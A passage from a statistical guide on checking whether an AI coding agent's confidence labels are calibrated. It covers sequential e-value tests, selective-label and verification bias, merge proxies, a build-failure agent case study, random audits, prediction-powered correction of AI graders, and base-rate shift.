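Every calculation so far assumes that the operator fixes the number of outcomes in advance and checks the results only once, but in practice a dashboard updates each morning. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, describe a weather forecaster who plans to evaluate a new model after a year but notices a strong bias after six months. An ordinary test isn't valid then, because the forecaster chose when to test after seeing the data. Waiting until the end of the year is no better, because an opposite bias in the second half could hide the first.

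Daily checks make a false alarm more likely because each check can produce one. Suppose an agent's high-confidence changes succeed exactly 90% of the time, and an operator uses an exact test with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm at any single check. If the operator checks once, after 30 outcomes, it takes at least seven failures to trigger an alarm, and the chance of a false one is 2.6%. If the operator checks after every outcome, an alarm can also come earlier, for example after two failures in the first three changes, three in the first eight or four in the first 14. The chance of a false alarm within 30 outcomes then rises to 10.7%. If the checks continue indefinitely, a false alarm is certain eventually.

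### A test that allows constant checking

The remedy is a running score that an honest label can rarely push high at any time. For the claim that high succeeds at least 90% of the time, the operator first picks a rate that would be worth catching, say 75%, and starts the score at 1. After each outcome the score changes by the ratio of its probability at 75% to its probability at 90%:

- after a success, multiply by 0.75/0.90 = 0.833
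- after a failure, multiply by 0.25/0.10 = 2.5

The alarm sounds if the score ever reaches 20. The 11 successes and one failure in the opening example give a score of 0.34.

The proof that false alarms stay below 5% is short. Suppose the claim is true, so that whatever has happened before, the next change succeeds with a probability $p$ of at least 0.9. The expected value of the next multiplier is

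$$p \cdot \frac{0.75}{0.90} + (1-p) \cdot \frac{0.25}{0.10} = 2.5 - \frac{5}{3}\,p \;\le\; 1$$

On average, then, the score never grows. Now imagine stopping at the first moment the score reaches 20, or after $n$ outcomes if it hasn't done so. Because the score starts at 1 and never grows on average, its expected value at the stopping point is at most 1. The score is never negative, and it is at least 20 whenever the alarm has sounded, so

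$$20 \times P(\text{alarm within } n \text{ outcomes}) \le 1$$

The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1 in 20. Since $n$ can be arbitrarily large, this limit holds for as long as the agent runs, however often the operator checks. This result is called Ville's inequality. An e-value is a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the claim is true, and the running score is a product of e-values. The score is similar to a method that Abraham Wald published in the 1940s. As Arnold and colleagues explain, Wald's version also has a lower boundary at which the tester stops and accepts the claim, which rarely suits continuous monitoring.

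How fast the alarm comes depends on the true rate. It is easiest to work with logarithms, because multiplying the score then becomes adding. If the true rate is 75%, the logarithm rises by an average of

$$0.75 \ln 0.833 + 0.25 \ln 2.5 = 0.092$$

per outcome. It has to reach $\ln 20 = 3.0$, which takes about 32 outcomes on average, or slightly more because the last failure usually carries the score past 20.

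| True success rate | Average outcomes before the alarm |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 12 |
| 75% | about 32 |
| 80% | about 80 |
| 85% | The score tends to shrink, so the alarm may never sound |

To catch an agent whose rate is 85%, an operator has to design the test for that rate, with multipliers of 0.944 and 1.5. The test then needs about 245 outcomes on average. The operator must choose the multipliers before seeing the outcomes they apply to, but can run both versions of the test side by side and raise an alarm when the average of the two scores reaches 20.

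*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that the average of several e-values is also an e-value, even if they depend on one another. An operator can therefore combine the tests for the three labels by averaging their e-values, without dividing the 5% among them.

Being able to look at any time requires only one more failure in this example. After 30 outcomes, the running score reaches 20 if there have been eight failures, while the fixed test requires seven. For a report that must contain a p-value, *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) converts the score by dividing 1 by the highest score so far. It also describes confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid at every look.

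A similar score can support the claim that the success rate for the high label is above 90%. The operator might multiply the score by 0.97/0.90 = 1.078 after each success and by 0.03/0.10 = 0.3 after each failure. If the true rate is 97%, the score reaches 20 after about 82 outcomes on average. With no failures, it reaches 20 after 40 outcomes, while a single check at the end would need 29.

The proof allows outcomes to depend on each other, but it requires the next change to have at least a 90% chance of success given everything that came before. Grouped outcomes can violate that requirement. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time in most code bases and 60% in one, its overall rate may be above 90%, but a week spent on the difficult one could set off the alarm. The alarm would reflect a real drop in success in that code base, but it wouldn't show that the label's overall rate is below 90%.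 Taking changes from the code bases in random order makes such an alarm less likely.

*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that simple multiplication loses its guarantee when later forecasts go out before earlier outcomes are known. It describes two remedies, one that changes the stopping rule and one that shrinks the multipliers. The coding agent's 30-day deadline creates this kind of delay, but simple multiplication remains valid if the outcomes are independent. The team should also wait for the deadline before entering any change, because failures usually become known before successes can be counted.

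A long good record makes the test slower to detect a decline. After 50 successes in a row, the score is about 0.0001. If the agent's true rate then drops to 75%, the alarm takes about 130 more outcomes on average instead of 32. Change-detection methods address this by restarting the score, as *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) does in a monitor for credit-risk models. Restarting at 1 every month and treating each month as a new test would bring back the problem of repeated looks. A team can avoid that by deciding in advance to start a new score each month for a year, count those not yet started as 1, and sound the alarm only when the average of all 12 reaches 20.

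## Outcomes that arrive late or never

The intervals in the previous section hold only if the graded changes are a random sample of their band. In the opening example, 70 of the 100 changes have no known outcome, and the other 30 are not a random sample. Outcomes can be missing or misleading for several reasons, which distort the count in different ways.

| Problem | Example | Effect on the count |
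|---|---|---|
| Still pending | A change went live ten days ago and has a 30-day deadline. | Known outcomes include too many failures, because failures become known first. |
| Never checked | Nobody looks at a high-confidence change again after it goes live. | Harmless only if the checked changes are a random sample. |
| Checked because something looked wrong | An alert leads an engineer to a faulty change. | The success rate can come out too low or too high. |
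| Altered by a reviewer | A reviewer repairs a medium-confidence change before it goes live. | The agent gets credit for the reviewer's work. |
| Replaced by a proxy | The team counts every change a project accepts as a success. | Depends on how the proxy goes wrong, and for which labels. |

The third problem can make the measured success rate too low or too high. Suppose 45 of 50 high-confidence changes succeed, so the true rate is 90%. Two of the five failures set off alerts, and engineers trace both. They also happen to check eight changes that worked. If the team counts only checked changes, the measured rate is 8 in 10, or 80%. If it counts every change without a known fault as a success, the measured rate is 48 in 50, or 96%.

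### How a gate distorts the audit

Machine learning researchers use the term "selective labels" when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. ("Labels" here means known outcomes, not confidence labels.) *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a judge learns whether a defendant reoffends only after releasing that defendant. If a decision depends on a score $f(X)$ and a threshold $\tau$, the outcome $Y$ is visible only when

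$$f(X) \ge \tau$$

D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that somebody wants to improve.

A confidence gate complicates this problem because outcomes are missing on both sides of the threshold. Nobody checks the work that passes, and reviewers may repair or reject the rest before anyone sees how it would have turned out.

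Medical researchers have studied a similar problem, verification bias, for decades. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of 500 people who have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Only 40 of the 400 people with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among people with a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But five cancers in 40 biopsies suggest about 50 among all 400 people with normal scans. Scaling both groups up to full size gives about 117 cancers, of which the scan caught about 67, or 57%.

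An operator can use the same correction to estimate how many of an agent's failures the gate holds back. Nine of the coding agent's 30 graded changes failed, and eight of those were medium or low, so the gate seems to have held back 89% of the failures. Scaling each band up to its full size gives

$$50 \times \tfrac{1}{12} = 4.2 \qquad 30 \times \tfrac{3}{10} = 9 \qquad 20 \times \tfrac{5}{8} = 12.5$$

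failures in the high, medium and low bands. The gate therefore held back about 21.5 of 25.7 failures, or 84%. With one more failure among the 12 graded high-confidence changes, the figure would be 72%, and with none it would be 100%.

Cronin and Vickers found the same fragility in simulated screening studies. When a tenth of the 5,000 people in a study had the definitive test, the corrected results varied about as much as those of a study with only 100 people.

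The correction assumes that only the label influenced which changes got checked. If that is true, figures that combine bands need correcting, but each band's own success rate does not. If engineers chose changes within a band for other reasons, that band's rate is wrong.

The error can be large enough to reverse the order of the labels. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from electrocardiograms (ECGs) which patients would need a blocked heart artery reopened or bypassed. Doctors know this only for patients who have an invasive test. Among those patients, the models had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77. For untested patients, the researchers had to use later heart problems and deaths as the outcome, and the AUROCs were 0.38 to 0.48, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

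Schubert and colleagues explain that a patient with a normal-looking ECG usually gets the invasive test only when something else worries the doctor. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with more disease. The change of outcome may explain part of the drop, but models trained on types of heart attack that show up clearly on an ECG still reached 0.68 to 0.71.

Selective checking can make an agent's high-confidence changes look less reliable than its medium-confidence ones. Suppose high-confidence changes succeed 95% of the time on most services and 60% on one fragile service, while medium-confidence changes succeed 75% of the time. If engineers check every medium-confidence change but only the high-confidence changes that touch the fragile service, they will record success rates of 60% for high confidence and 75% for medium.

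Reweighting can't always fix this. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the decision-makers used no hidden information. One reason is that reweighting uses checked cases to represent similar unchecked ones, and a strict rule for choosing which cases to check may leave some unchecked cases with no similar checked ones.

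Bands can also differ in how strictly people check them. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results had the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on follow-up that showed no sign of a blood clot. The specimen statement has a similar weakness. A small fault in a medium-confidence change counts as a failure if the reviewer corrects it, while the same fault in a high-confidence change counts only if somebody notices it within 30 days. This difference could explain part of the gap between 92% and 70% in the opening example.

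### When a proxy stands in for the outcome

Software teams often count a change as a success once it is merged, meaning accepted into the project's code. If a gate automatically merges every high-confidence change, the merge rate for those changes is 100% however bad the work is.

When people do decide, a rejection is weak evidence of failure. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read the records of 353 rejected changes by coding agents. They attributed 36% to clear failures by the agent and 31% to other causes, such as duplicate work, and found no visible reason for the remaining 33%. So the agent was at fault in between 36% and 69% of the rejections. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), reviewers had abandoned 38% of 600 rejected changes.

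A merge also doesn't show whether the agent needed a reviewer's help. Peralta and colleagues found that 15% of 364 merged changes needed a reviewer's comments or code. These included 29 of 49 merged changes from GitHub's Copilot and 1 of 167 from OpenAI's Codex, so the two agents' merge rates don't measure the same thing. A merged change may not solve the problem either. *Merged, but Did It Fix the Issue?* (2026) examined 536 reported issues with at least one merged change and found that 60 had no merged change that fixed the issue.

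Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) uses merges to decide which sessions of its agent Devin did useful work. Cognition acknowledges that this excludes some useful sessions and includes changes whose defects are discovered after the merge. That may be acceptable for estimating hours saved across thousands of sessions, but an audit of confidence labels needs data on those defects.

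Another proxy, whether anybody edits the code later, can overstate the failure rate. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 4,505 merged changes by agents for 30 days. For 23% of them, somebody merged a later fix that touched one of the same files. Human annotators and an AI grader judged whether each fix repaired the original change, and found such a repair for only 4.5% of all the changes. Counting every later fix to the same file as a failure would have overstated the failure rate about fivefold.

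The reason for an edit matters too. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) found that developers in 182 projects changed or removed agents' code about as often as human code overall, but corrected it at a 46% higher rate. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analyzed the same 854,139 lines in many ways. For Devin's code, 15 of 22 analyses showed that people modified it sooner than human code when the calculation treated lines as independent, but only three did when it allowed for lines coming from the same project. A team that uses such a proxy should define it in advance, as it would the outcome itself.

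### Mendral's build-failure agent

Mendral sells agents that investigate failures in automated software builds and tests. Alba's *How We Know If Our Agent Is Right*, the company's own account, reports that the agent completed 35,305 investigations over 60 days in 2026. The agent gives each diagnosis a confidence score, and by default Mendral proposes a fix automatically only when the score is 90 or more.

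Hardly anybody told the company whether the diagnoses were right. Engineers clicked thumbs up or down for 70 investigations. Alba gives this as 0.14% of the total, but the reported counts work out to 0.20%. Customers also asked for 94 reassessments because they thought the agent was wrong.

Customers merged 68% of the 628 automatic fixes they decided on. Mendral closely reviewed three fixes rejected by the customer with the worst record, which had merged one of 14, and found all three diagnoses correct. In one case the team made the same repair in a different file, and in another it deleted the broken test. In the third it left the problem alone, and the failure keeps recurring. A rejected fix can therefore follow a correct diagnosis, but three cases from one customer, judged by the agent's own developer, can't show how common this is.

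Alba also reports what happened to the findings at each score. The last column below shows what the resolved share would be if engineers eventually dismissed every open finding, and what it would be if they resolved them all.

| Score | Findings | Resolved | Dismissed | Open | Possible resolved share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 353 | 154 | 88 | 111 | 44% to 75% |
| 70 | 712 | 372 | 150 | 190 | 52% to 79% |
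| 80 | 1,554 | 798 | 382 | 374 | 51% to 75% |
| 90 | 6,230 | 2,566 | 2,594 | 1,070 | 41% to 58% |
| 100 | 36 | 30 | 2 | 4 | 83% to 94% |

Engineers dismissed 42% of findings with a confidence score of 90 and 21% of those with a score of 70, and most scores fall in this range. Alba concludes that the agent is more likely to be wrong when it claims more confidence, but the counts don't establish this.

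The open findings are the smaller problem. The resolved share will probably stay lower at 90 than at 70, though the order could still change because the ranges of possible final shares overlap between 52% and 58%. Even if engineers resolved none of the open findings at 70, they would have to resolve at least 64% of those at 90 for the two shares to match. So far, they have resolved 50% of the closed findings at 90 and 71% of those at 70.

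The larger difficulty is that a dismissal doesn't necessarily mean the diagnosis was wrong. Engineers marked only 81 findings as invalid across all scores. Even if all of them had scored 90, they would make up 3% of the 2,594 dismissals at that score. The other dismissals could be duplicates or problems that the team chose not to fix. Alba suspects that many of those diagnoses were wrong too, but gives no count. If an obvious failure keeps recurring and produces many high-scoring duplicates, dismissals will rise with confidence even when the diagnoses are right. The automatic fixes at 90 and above may also change how engineers close findings with those scores.

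"Resolved" is also an imperfect measure, since Mendral's system treats a workaround and a real repair alike. Some errors emerge late. The agent reported 90% confidence that a warning in the logs had caused one customer's failures. Eight days later, an automatic reassessment found that the warning appeared 52 times in every job, including those that passed, and that the failing machines had lost contact with the server. New events or the passage of time trigger these reassessments, so the reassessed findings aren't a random sample.

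If engineers judged the diagnoses in a random sample of 50 findings at each of the two scores, their judgments would be better evidence about calibration than all 6,942 findings are now.

### Bounds that need no assumptions

The range in the Mendral table is a worst-case bound. With $s$ known successes, $f$ known failures and $u$ unknown outcomes, a band's success rate must satisfy

$$\frac{s}{s+f+u} \;\le\; \text{rate} \;\le\; \frac{s+u}{s+f+u}$$

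The width of the range is the share of outcomes that are unknown. For the coding agent, the bounds are 22% to 98% for high, 23% to 90% for medium and 15% to 75% for low. These ranges overlap so much that they provide almost no evidence about whether the labels are in the right order.

Bounds are more useful for refuting a claim than for supporting one. If the team knew of six failures among the 50 high-confidence changes, at most 88% could have succeeded, even if all the others did. To support a claim of at least 90% with bounds alone, the team would have to grade at least 45 of the 50. The bounds cover only the changes already made, so a conclusion about future work also needs a binomial interval.

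### Waiting for outcomes

The simplest way to handle pending outcomes is to wait for each change's deadline before counting it, even if it has already failed. The deadline has to be long enough for failures to appear. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that about half of the first repairs within 30 days came in the first week, so a seven-day deadline would have missed roughly half of those failures.

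Waiting leaves out recent evidence, which a survival curve can use. *Will It Survive?* (2026) applies this method to agents' code and treats lines that nobody has modified by the end of the study as censored, meaning that their eventual fate is unknown. The usual estimate, named after Kaplan and Meier, is

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $S(t)$ is the share of changes still working at age $t$, $d_i$ is the number that fail at age $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number that were still working and under observation just before then.

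Suppose 50 high-confidence changes have gone live: 20 of them at least 30 days ago, 14 of them 15 days ago and 16 of them eight days ago. Two fail at an age of three days, one from the oldest group and one from the newest. One from the middle group fails at ten days, when 33 are under observation, and one from the oldest group fails at 20 days, when 19 are. The estimated share that survives 30 days is

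$$\frac{48}{50} \times \frac{32}{33} \times \frac{18}{19} = 88\%$$

Counting all pending changes as successes gives 92%. Dropping the pending changes but keeping every known failure gives 18 successes in 22, or 82%. Using only the 20 oldest changes gives 90%, which is a fair estimate but more subject to chance.

The survival curve assumes that new changes will fail at the same ages as old ones, so the team shouldn't combine data from different versions of the agent. If somebody removes a change for a reason unrelated to failure, the team can treat it as censored on that day. The curve can't correct for faults that nobody notices.

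### Random audits

To learn about unnoticed faults, somebody has to check work that shows no sign of trouble. The team gives every change a known chance of a check, above zero in every band, and lets a random number generator choose. If change $i$ had probability $\pi_i$ of a check and $y_i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the estimated success rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_i y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i}$$

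where the sums run over the checked changes. A change with a one in ten chance of a check stands for ten changes.

Suppose 20 of 500 high-confidence changes set off an alert. The team checks all 20, so $\pi$ is 1, and finds that 16 failed. It also draws 48 of the other 480 at random, so $\pi$ is 0.1, and finds that 46 succeeded. The estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{4 + 46 \times 10}{20 + 48 \times 10} = 93\%$$

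The unweighted success rate is 74% (50 of the 68 checked changes). Counting every change without a known fault as a success would give 96%.

Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate is still quite uncertain. One more failure in the random sample would lower it to 91%, and one fewer would raise it to 95%. An exact 95% interval for the 48 random checks gives a range of about 83% to 96% for the whole band.

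A random audit can also help when the first outcomes were graded haphazardly. In the opening example, nobody knows why the team graded those 12 high-confidence changes and not the other 38. The team can count the 12 as their own group, then grade 20 of the 38, chosen at random. If 19 of those 20 succeeded, the estimated success rate for the high-confidence band is $(11 + 0.95 \times 38)/50$, or 94%.

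The judge should apply the same checks to work at every confidence level. For medium- and low-confidence work, the judge should test the agent's original submission, saved before any reviewer edits, in a copy of the system where a failure does no harm. This also provides outcomes for changes that reviewers rejected.

Some companies already do part of this. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that run agents. Those that used an AI grader sent low-confidence cases to experts and checked a random share of the high-confidence ones. One of these teams, which runs an insurance agent, gets its other feedback late, as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

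### Correcting an AI grader with human grades

An AI grader can judge all 500 changes, but its verdicts are still a proxy. In simulations by Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, using raw AI grades to compare two systems could produce false findings about 37% of the time, even when the grader agreed with people well enough for a kappa of 0.81. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.)

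Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, uses a few human grades to estimate the grader's average error and subtracts it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed it to work without any assumptions about the AI model. If the grader's verdicts are $\hat y$ and people grade $n$ of the $N$ changes at random, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat y_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (\hat y_j - y_j)$$

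Suppose the grader passes 450 of 500 high-confidence changes, or 90%. Engineers grade a random 50, of which the grader passed 46. They reject the four changes that the grader rejected and two that it passed, leaving 44. The grader's pass rate on the sample was therefore 4 percentage points too high, and PPI subtracts this from 90% to get 86%. The human grades alone would give 88%. The PPI estimate is lower because the grader passed 92% of the sample but only 90% of all the changes, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than the rest.

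*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased and derives its variance, which for separate samples is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat y - y)}{n}$$

where $p$ is the share of changes the grader passes. In the example, the 95% margin is roughly 6 points either way, compared with 9 for the human grades alone. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human grades that would be equally informative without the grader:

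$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - n/N)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human ones. In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.64, so the 50 human grades combined with the grader's verdicts are about as informative as 117 human grades alone.

High agreement doesn't guarantee a gain like this. Suppose another grader misses four of the six faults and wrongly fails one good change. It agrees with the engineers on 45 of the 50 changes, or 90%, slightly more than the 88% a grader would get by passing everything. Its $\rho^2$ is only 0.18, so adding its grades makes the 50 human grades about as informative as 60.

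With a poor enough grader, basic PPI can do worse than the human grades alone. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this by giving the grader a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat p = \bar y_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(\bar{\hat y}_{\text{all}} - \bar{\hat y}_{\text{sample}})$$

A weight of 1 gives the basic estimate, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. The method picks the weight that makes the estimate most precise, but it can only approximate that weight when the sample is very small.

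Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades for each group being compared, and never fewer than 15. Three labels would therefore need about 90 grades, three times as many as the coding team has. A grader is worth using if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4 and not if it is below 0.2. The team should adjust the grader's instructions using changes other than those used for the correction, or the correction will understate the grader's errors. Perfect agreement on a small sample is also misleading, because PPI then treats the grader as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary cases, one change that the grader wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails.

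### Graders with the same blind spots

When an agent fails on a task it labeled high confidence, it didn't expect the failure, so a grader built on a similar model may miss it too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more alike when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Using a grader from another developer only partly helps. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that mixing model families made errors less correlated but didn't remove the shared blind spot.

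This makes it risky to measure a grader's error rates on one band and apply them to another. An older correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, does so if the team reuses the rates. If the grader passes a share $p$ of all changes, a share $q_1$ of the good ones and fails a share $q_0$ of the faulty ones, the estimated success rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

Suppose the grader passes 94% of high-confidence changes and 98% of good changes. If it catches 60% of faulty changes marked high, as it perhaps did with those marked medium, the estimated success rate for high-confidence changes is 93%. If it catches only 30%, the estimate is 86%, which is below the claimed minimum.

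*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports differences of this size between models. It compares them using the denominator of the formula, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that can't tell right from wrong. When Gemma 4 31B graded answers to biology questions, it scored 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3, an older model in its own family. Belonging to the same family can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral Large, from a different developer, also scored much lower on Gemma 3's answers (0.09) than on Qwen 2.5's (0.38).

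A grader that misses some of the same faults as the agent can still find others with little effort, and each fault an engineer confirms lowers the upper bound on the band's success rate. The grader's results can also make an estimate of that rate more precise if people grade a random sample from the same band. The shared errors then reduce the gain in precision but don't bias the estimate. If people grade only the changes the grader marks as failures, they will never see the faults it misses.

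A small random sample of human-graded changes may contain none of the faults that both the agent and the grader miss. If 2% of high-confidence changes have such a fault, a random sample of 30 of those changes has a 55% chance of containing none.

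## When the mix of tasks changes

A random audit shows how often an agent's high-confidence work succeeded on the tasks it had at the time. If the tasks change, that figure can become wrong even if the agent assigns its labels as before.

Suppose a coding agent gives a high-confidence label to 70% of the changes that will succeed and 30% of those that will fail. In the first month it does routine maintenance, and 80% of its changes succeed. In the second month it gets more of the work it tends to fail at, and only 50% succeed.

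| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that succeed | 800 | 500 |
| Successes labeled high | 560 | 350 |
| Changes that fail | 200 | 500 |
| Failures labeled high | 60 | 150 |
| Success rate of the high band | 560 of 620 (90%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |

The agent mislabels the same share of its failures in both months, but it has more failures in the second month. As a result, the share of failures among the high-confidence changes that the gate lets through rises from one in ten to three in ten.

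### From the base rate to the meaning of a label

*A general framework for forecast verification* (Murphy and Winkler, 1987) describes two ways to break down a record of forecasts and outcomes. An analyst can calculate how often the event followed each forecast or, for each outcome, how often each forecast had been given. The second is more useful here because those shares (70% and 30%) stayed the same while the base rate fell.

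Let $S$ be success, $F$ failure and $H$ a high label. The share of all changes that are both successful and labeled high is $P(S \mid H)\,P(H)$, and it is also $P(H \mid S)\,P(S)$. The same holds for failures. Dividing the equation for successes by the one for failures cancels $P(H)$:

$$\frac{P(S \mid H)}{P(F \mid H)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(F)} \times \frac{P(H \mid S)}{P(H \mid F)}$$

The left side is the odds of success for a high-confidence change (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure). The right side multiplies the base-rate odds by the label's likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the agent is to give the label to a success as to a failure. Here the ratio is 0.70/0.30 = 2.33. At a base rate of 80%, the odds are 4 × 2.33 = 9.3, or a 90% chance of success. At a base rate of 50%, they are 1 × 2.33 = 2.33, or a 70% chance.

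The rule also gives the lowest base rate at which a label meets its minimum success rate. For the high label, that minimum is 90%, or odds of 9, so this agent needs base-rate odds of at least 9/2.33 = 3.86, which is a base rate of 79%. The label only just met its minimum in the first month.

For the coding agent in the opening example, weighting each band by its size gives likelihood ratios of about 3.8 for high, 0.81 for medium and 0.21 for low. The ratio for medium is below 1, so a medium label is weak evidence of failure, even though 70% of the graded medium changes succeeded. If the base rate fell from 74% to 50% and the ratios held, the success rates would be 79% for high, 45% for medium and 17% for low, and neither high nor medium would meet the specimen statement.

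### A test on the hurricane forecasts

The 2007 tables from Brown and colleagues can be used to test the rule, because the same forecasters used the same three ranges in two ocean basins with different base rates. Storms followed 13% of the Atlantic forecasts and 31% of the eastern Pacific ones. If the likelihood ratios are the same in both basins, the Atlantic ratios and the eastern Pacific base rate should be enough to predict how often storms followed each label in the eastern Pacific.

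The published percentages correspond to about 12 Atlantic storms after low forecasts, 47 after medium and 35 after high. Forecasters had therefore given a high label in 35 of the 94 cases in which a storm formed (37%) and in 18 of the 611 in which none did (3%), a ratio of 12.6. In the eastern Pacific, storms formed in 113 cases and did not form in 257, so the base-rate odds were 0.44. Multiplying these odds by the Atlantic ratio gives odds of 5.6, or an 85% chance of a storm after a high forecast in the eastern Pacific.

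| Label | Atlantic, observed | Likelihood ratio | Eastern Pacific, predicted | Eastern Pacific, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3% | 0.21 | 8% | 6% |
| Medium | 18% | 1.4 | 38% | 47% |
| High | 66% | 12.6 | 85% | 90% |

The difference in base rates accounts for 20 of the 29 points between the basins for the medium label and 19 of the 24 for the high label. For the low label, the predicted gap is slightly larger than the actual one.

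Part of the remaining gap may come from how the forecasters used the labels. If they had labeled eastern Pacific forecasts the way they labeled Atlantic ones, about 13% would have been high, but only 8% were. A label that forecasters use more sparingly should be right more often. Chance is another possible explanation. For the next two eastern Pacific seasons, the same calculation predicts that storms would follow 12% of low, 53% of medium and 82% of high forecasts. The observed rates were 18%, 42% and 80%. The prediction for medium was too low in 2007 and too high afterward, so the error doesn't look like a stable difference between the basins.

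### When the ratio stays the same

Doctors use the same rule for diagnostic tests. A positive result is more likely to be right where the disease is common. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat a test's sensitivity and specificity (the shares of sick and healthy people it classifies correctly) as stable for practical purposes. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* gives reasons for more caution. An exercise test for heart disease had a likelihood ratio of 17.0 for a positive result in people with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in people with higher blood pressure. Using the first figure for the second group would greatly overstate how much a positive result raises the odds of disease.

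Machine learning researchers call the assumption of stable ratios label shift. "Label" here means the outcome, so the term describes a change in the base rate. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) consider the assumption reasonable for diagnosis, because diseases cause symptoms and a disease can become more common without its symptoms changing. They add that the assumption fails when something unobserved affects both the outcome and the evidence. For an agent, task difficulty affects both whether it succeeds and which confidence label it chooses.

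Suppose an agent perfectly judged each task's chance of success and labeled a task "high" only when that chance was at least 90%. If its tasks became harder, it would use the label less often, but the tasks labeled "high" would still have at least a 90% chance of success. The rule would wrongly predict a decline.

Real agents probably fall somewhere between these two cases. In the command-line experiments described earlier, models lowered their predictions for harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell. The question-answering model that Alves and Vermeersch tested was less accurate overall on six new collections of questions. Given that lower overall accuracy, the rule with a fixed likelihood ratio predicts 89% accuracy for the answers that passed the threshold. The actual figure was 88%, down from 95%. The calculation pools the six collections, but it suggests that the lower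 base rate explains most of the drop in accuracy among answers that passed.

### Reading the base rate from the labels

To use the rule, an operator needs the current base rate, which seems to require new outcomes. But if the likelihood ratios have stayed the same, the labels themselves reveal it. The agent in the first table gives high to 70% of its successes and 30% of its failures, so if the base rate is $b$, the share of all changes it labels high is

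$$s = 0.70\,b + 0.30\,(1-b) = 0.30 + 0.40\,b$$

Solving for the base rate gives

$$b = \frac{s - 0.30}{0.40}$$

In the second month, the share of high labels falls from 62% to 50%, which implies a base rate of 50%. The operator can see this as soon as the labels arrive, long before any change reaches its 30-day deadline.

Lipton and colleagues describe a similar case. In August, a clinic starts using a model that reads chest X-rays, and it flags 0.1% of patients as having pneumonia. In January it flags 5%. Their method estimates the real pneumonia rate from the model's old error rates and the new share of flagged patients, and it works even if the model is biased or badly calibrated.

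The formula is the Rogan-Gladen estimator from the discussion of AI graders, with the agent's high label in place of the grader's pass. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it partly because it stays valid when the base rate differs between the graded cases and the new ones. Their variance formula shows how far to trust the answer. If $h$ is the share of successes labeled high, $f$ the share of failures labeled high, $N$ the number of new labels, and $m_S$ and $m_F$ the numbers of old graded successes and failures, the variance of the estimated base rate is approximately

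$$\frac{1}{(h-f)^2}\left[\frac{s(1-s)}{N} + b^2\,\frac{h(1-h)}{m_S} + (1-b)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_F}\right]$$

If the 70% and 30% are known exactly, 500 new labels give a 95% margin of 11 points either way in the second month. The margin grows to 30 points if those two figures are estimated from 80 graded successes and 20 graded failures. Most of the added uncertainty comes from the failures, because so few were graded.

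The opening example has even fewer graded outcomes. If the share of high labels there fell from 50% to 40%, the formula would give a base rate of 52%. One more failure among the 12 graded high-confidence changes would make the estimate 38%, and one fewer would make it 63%. A team with 30 graded outcomes can treat a shift in the share of high labels as a warning that something has changed, but can't use it to measure the base rate.

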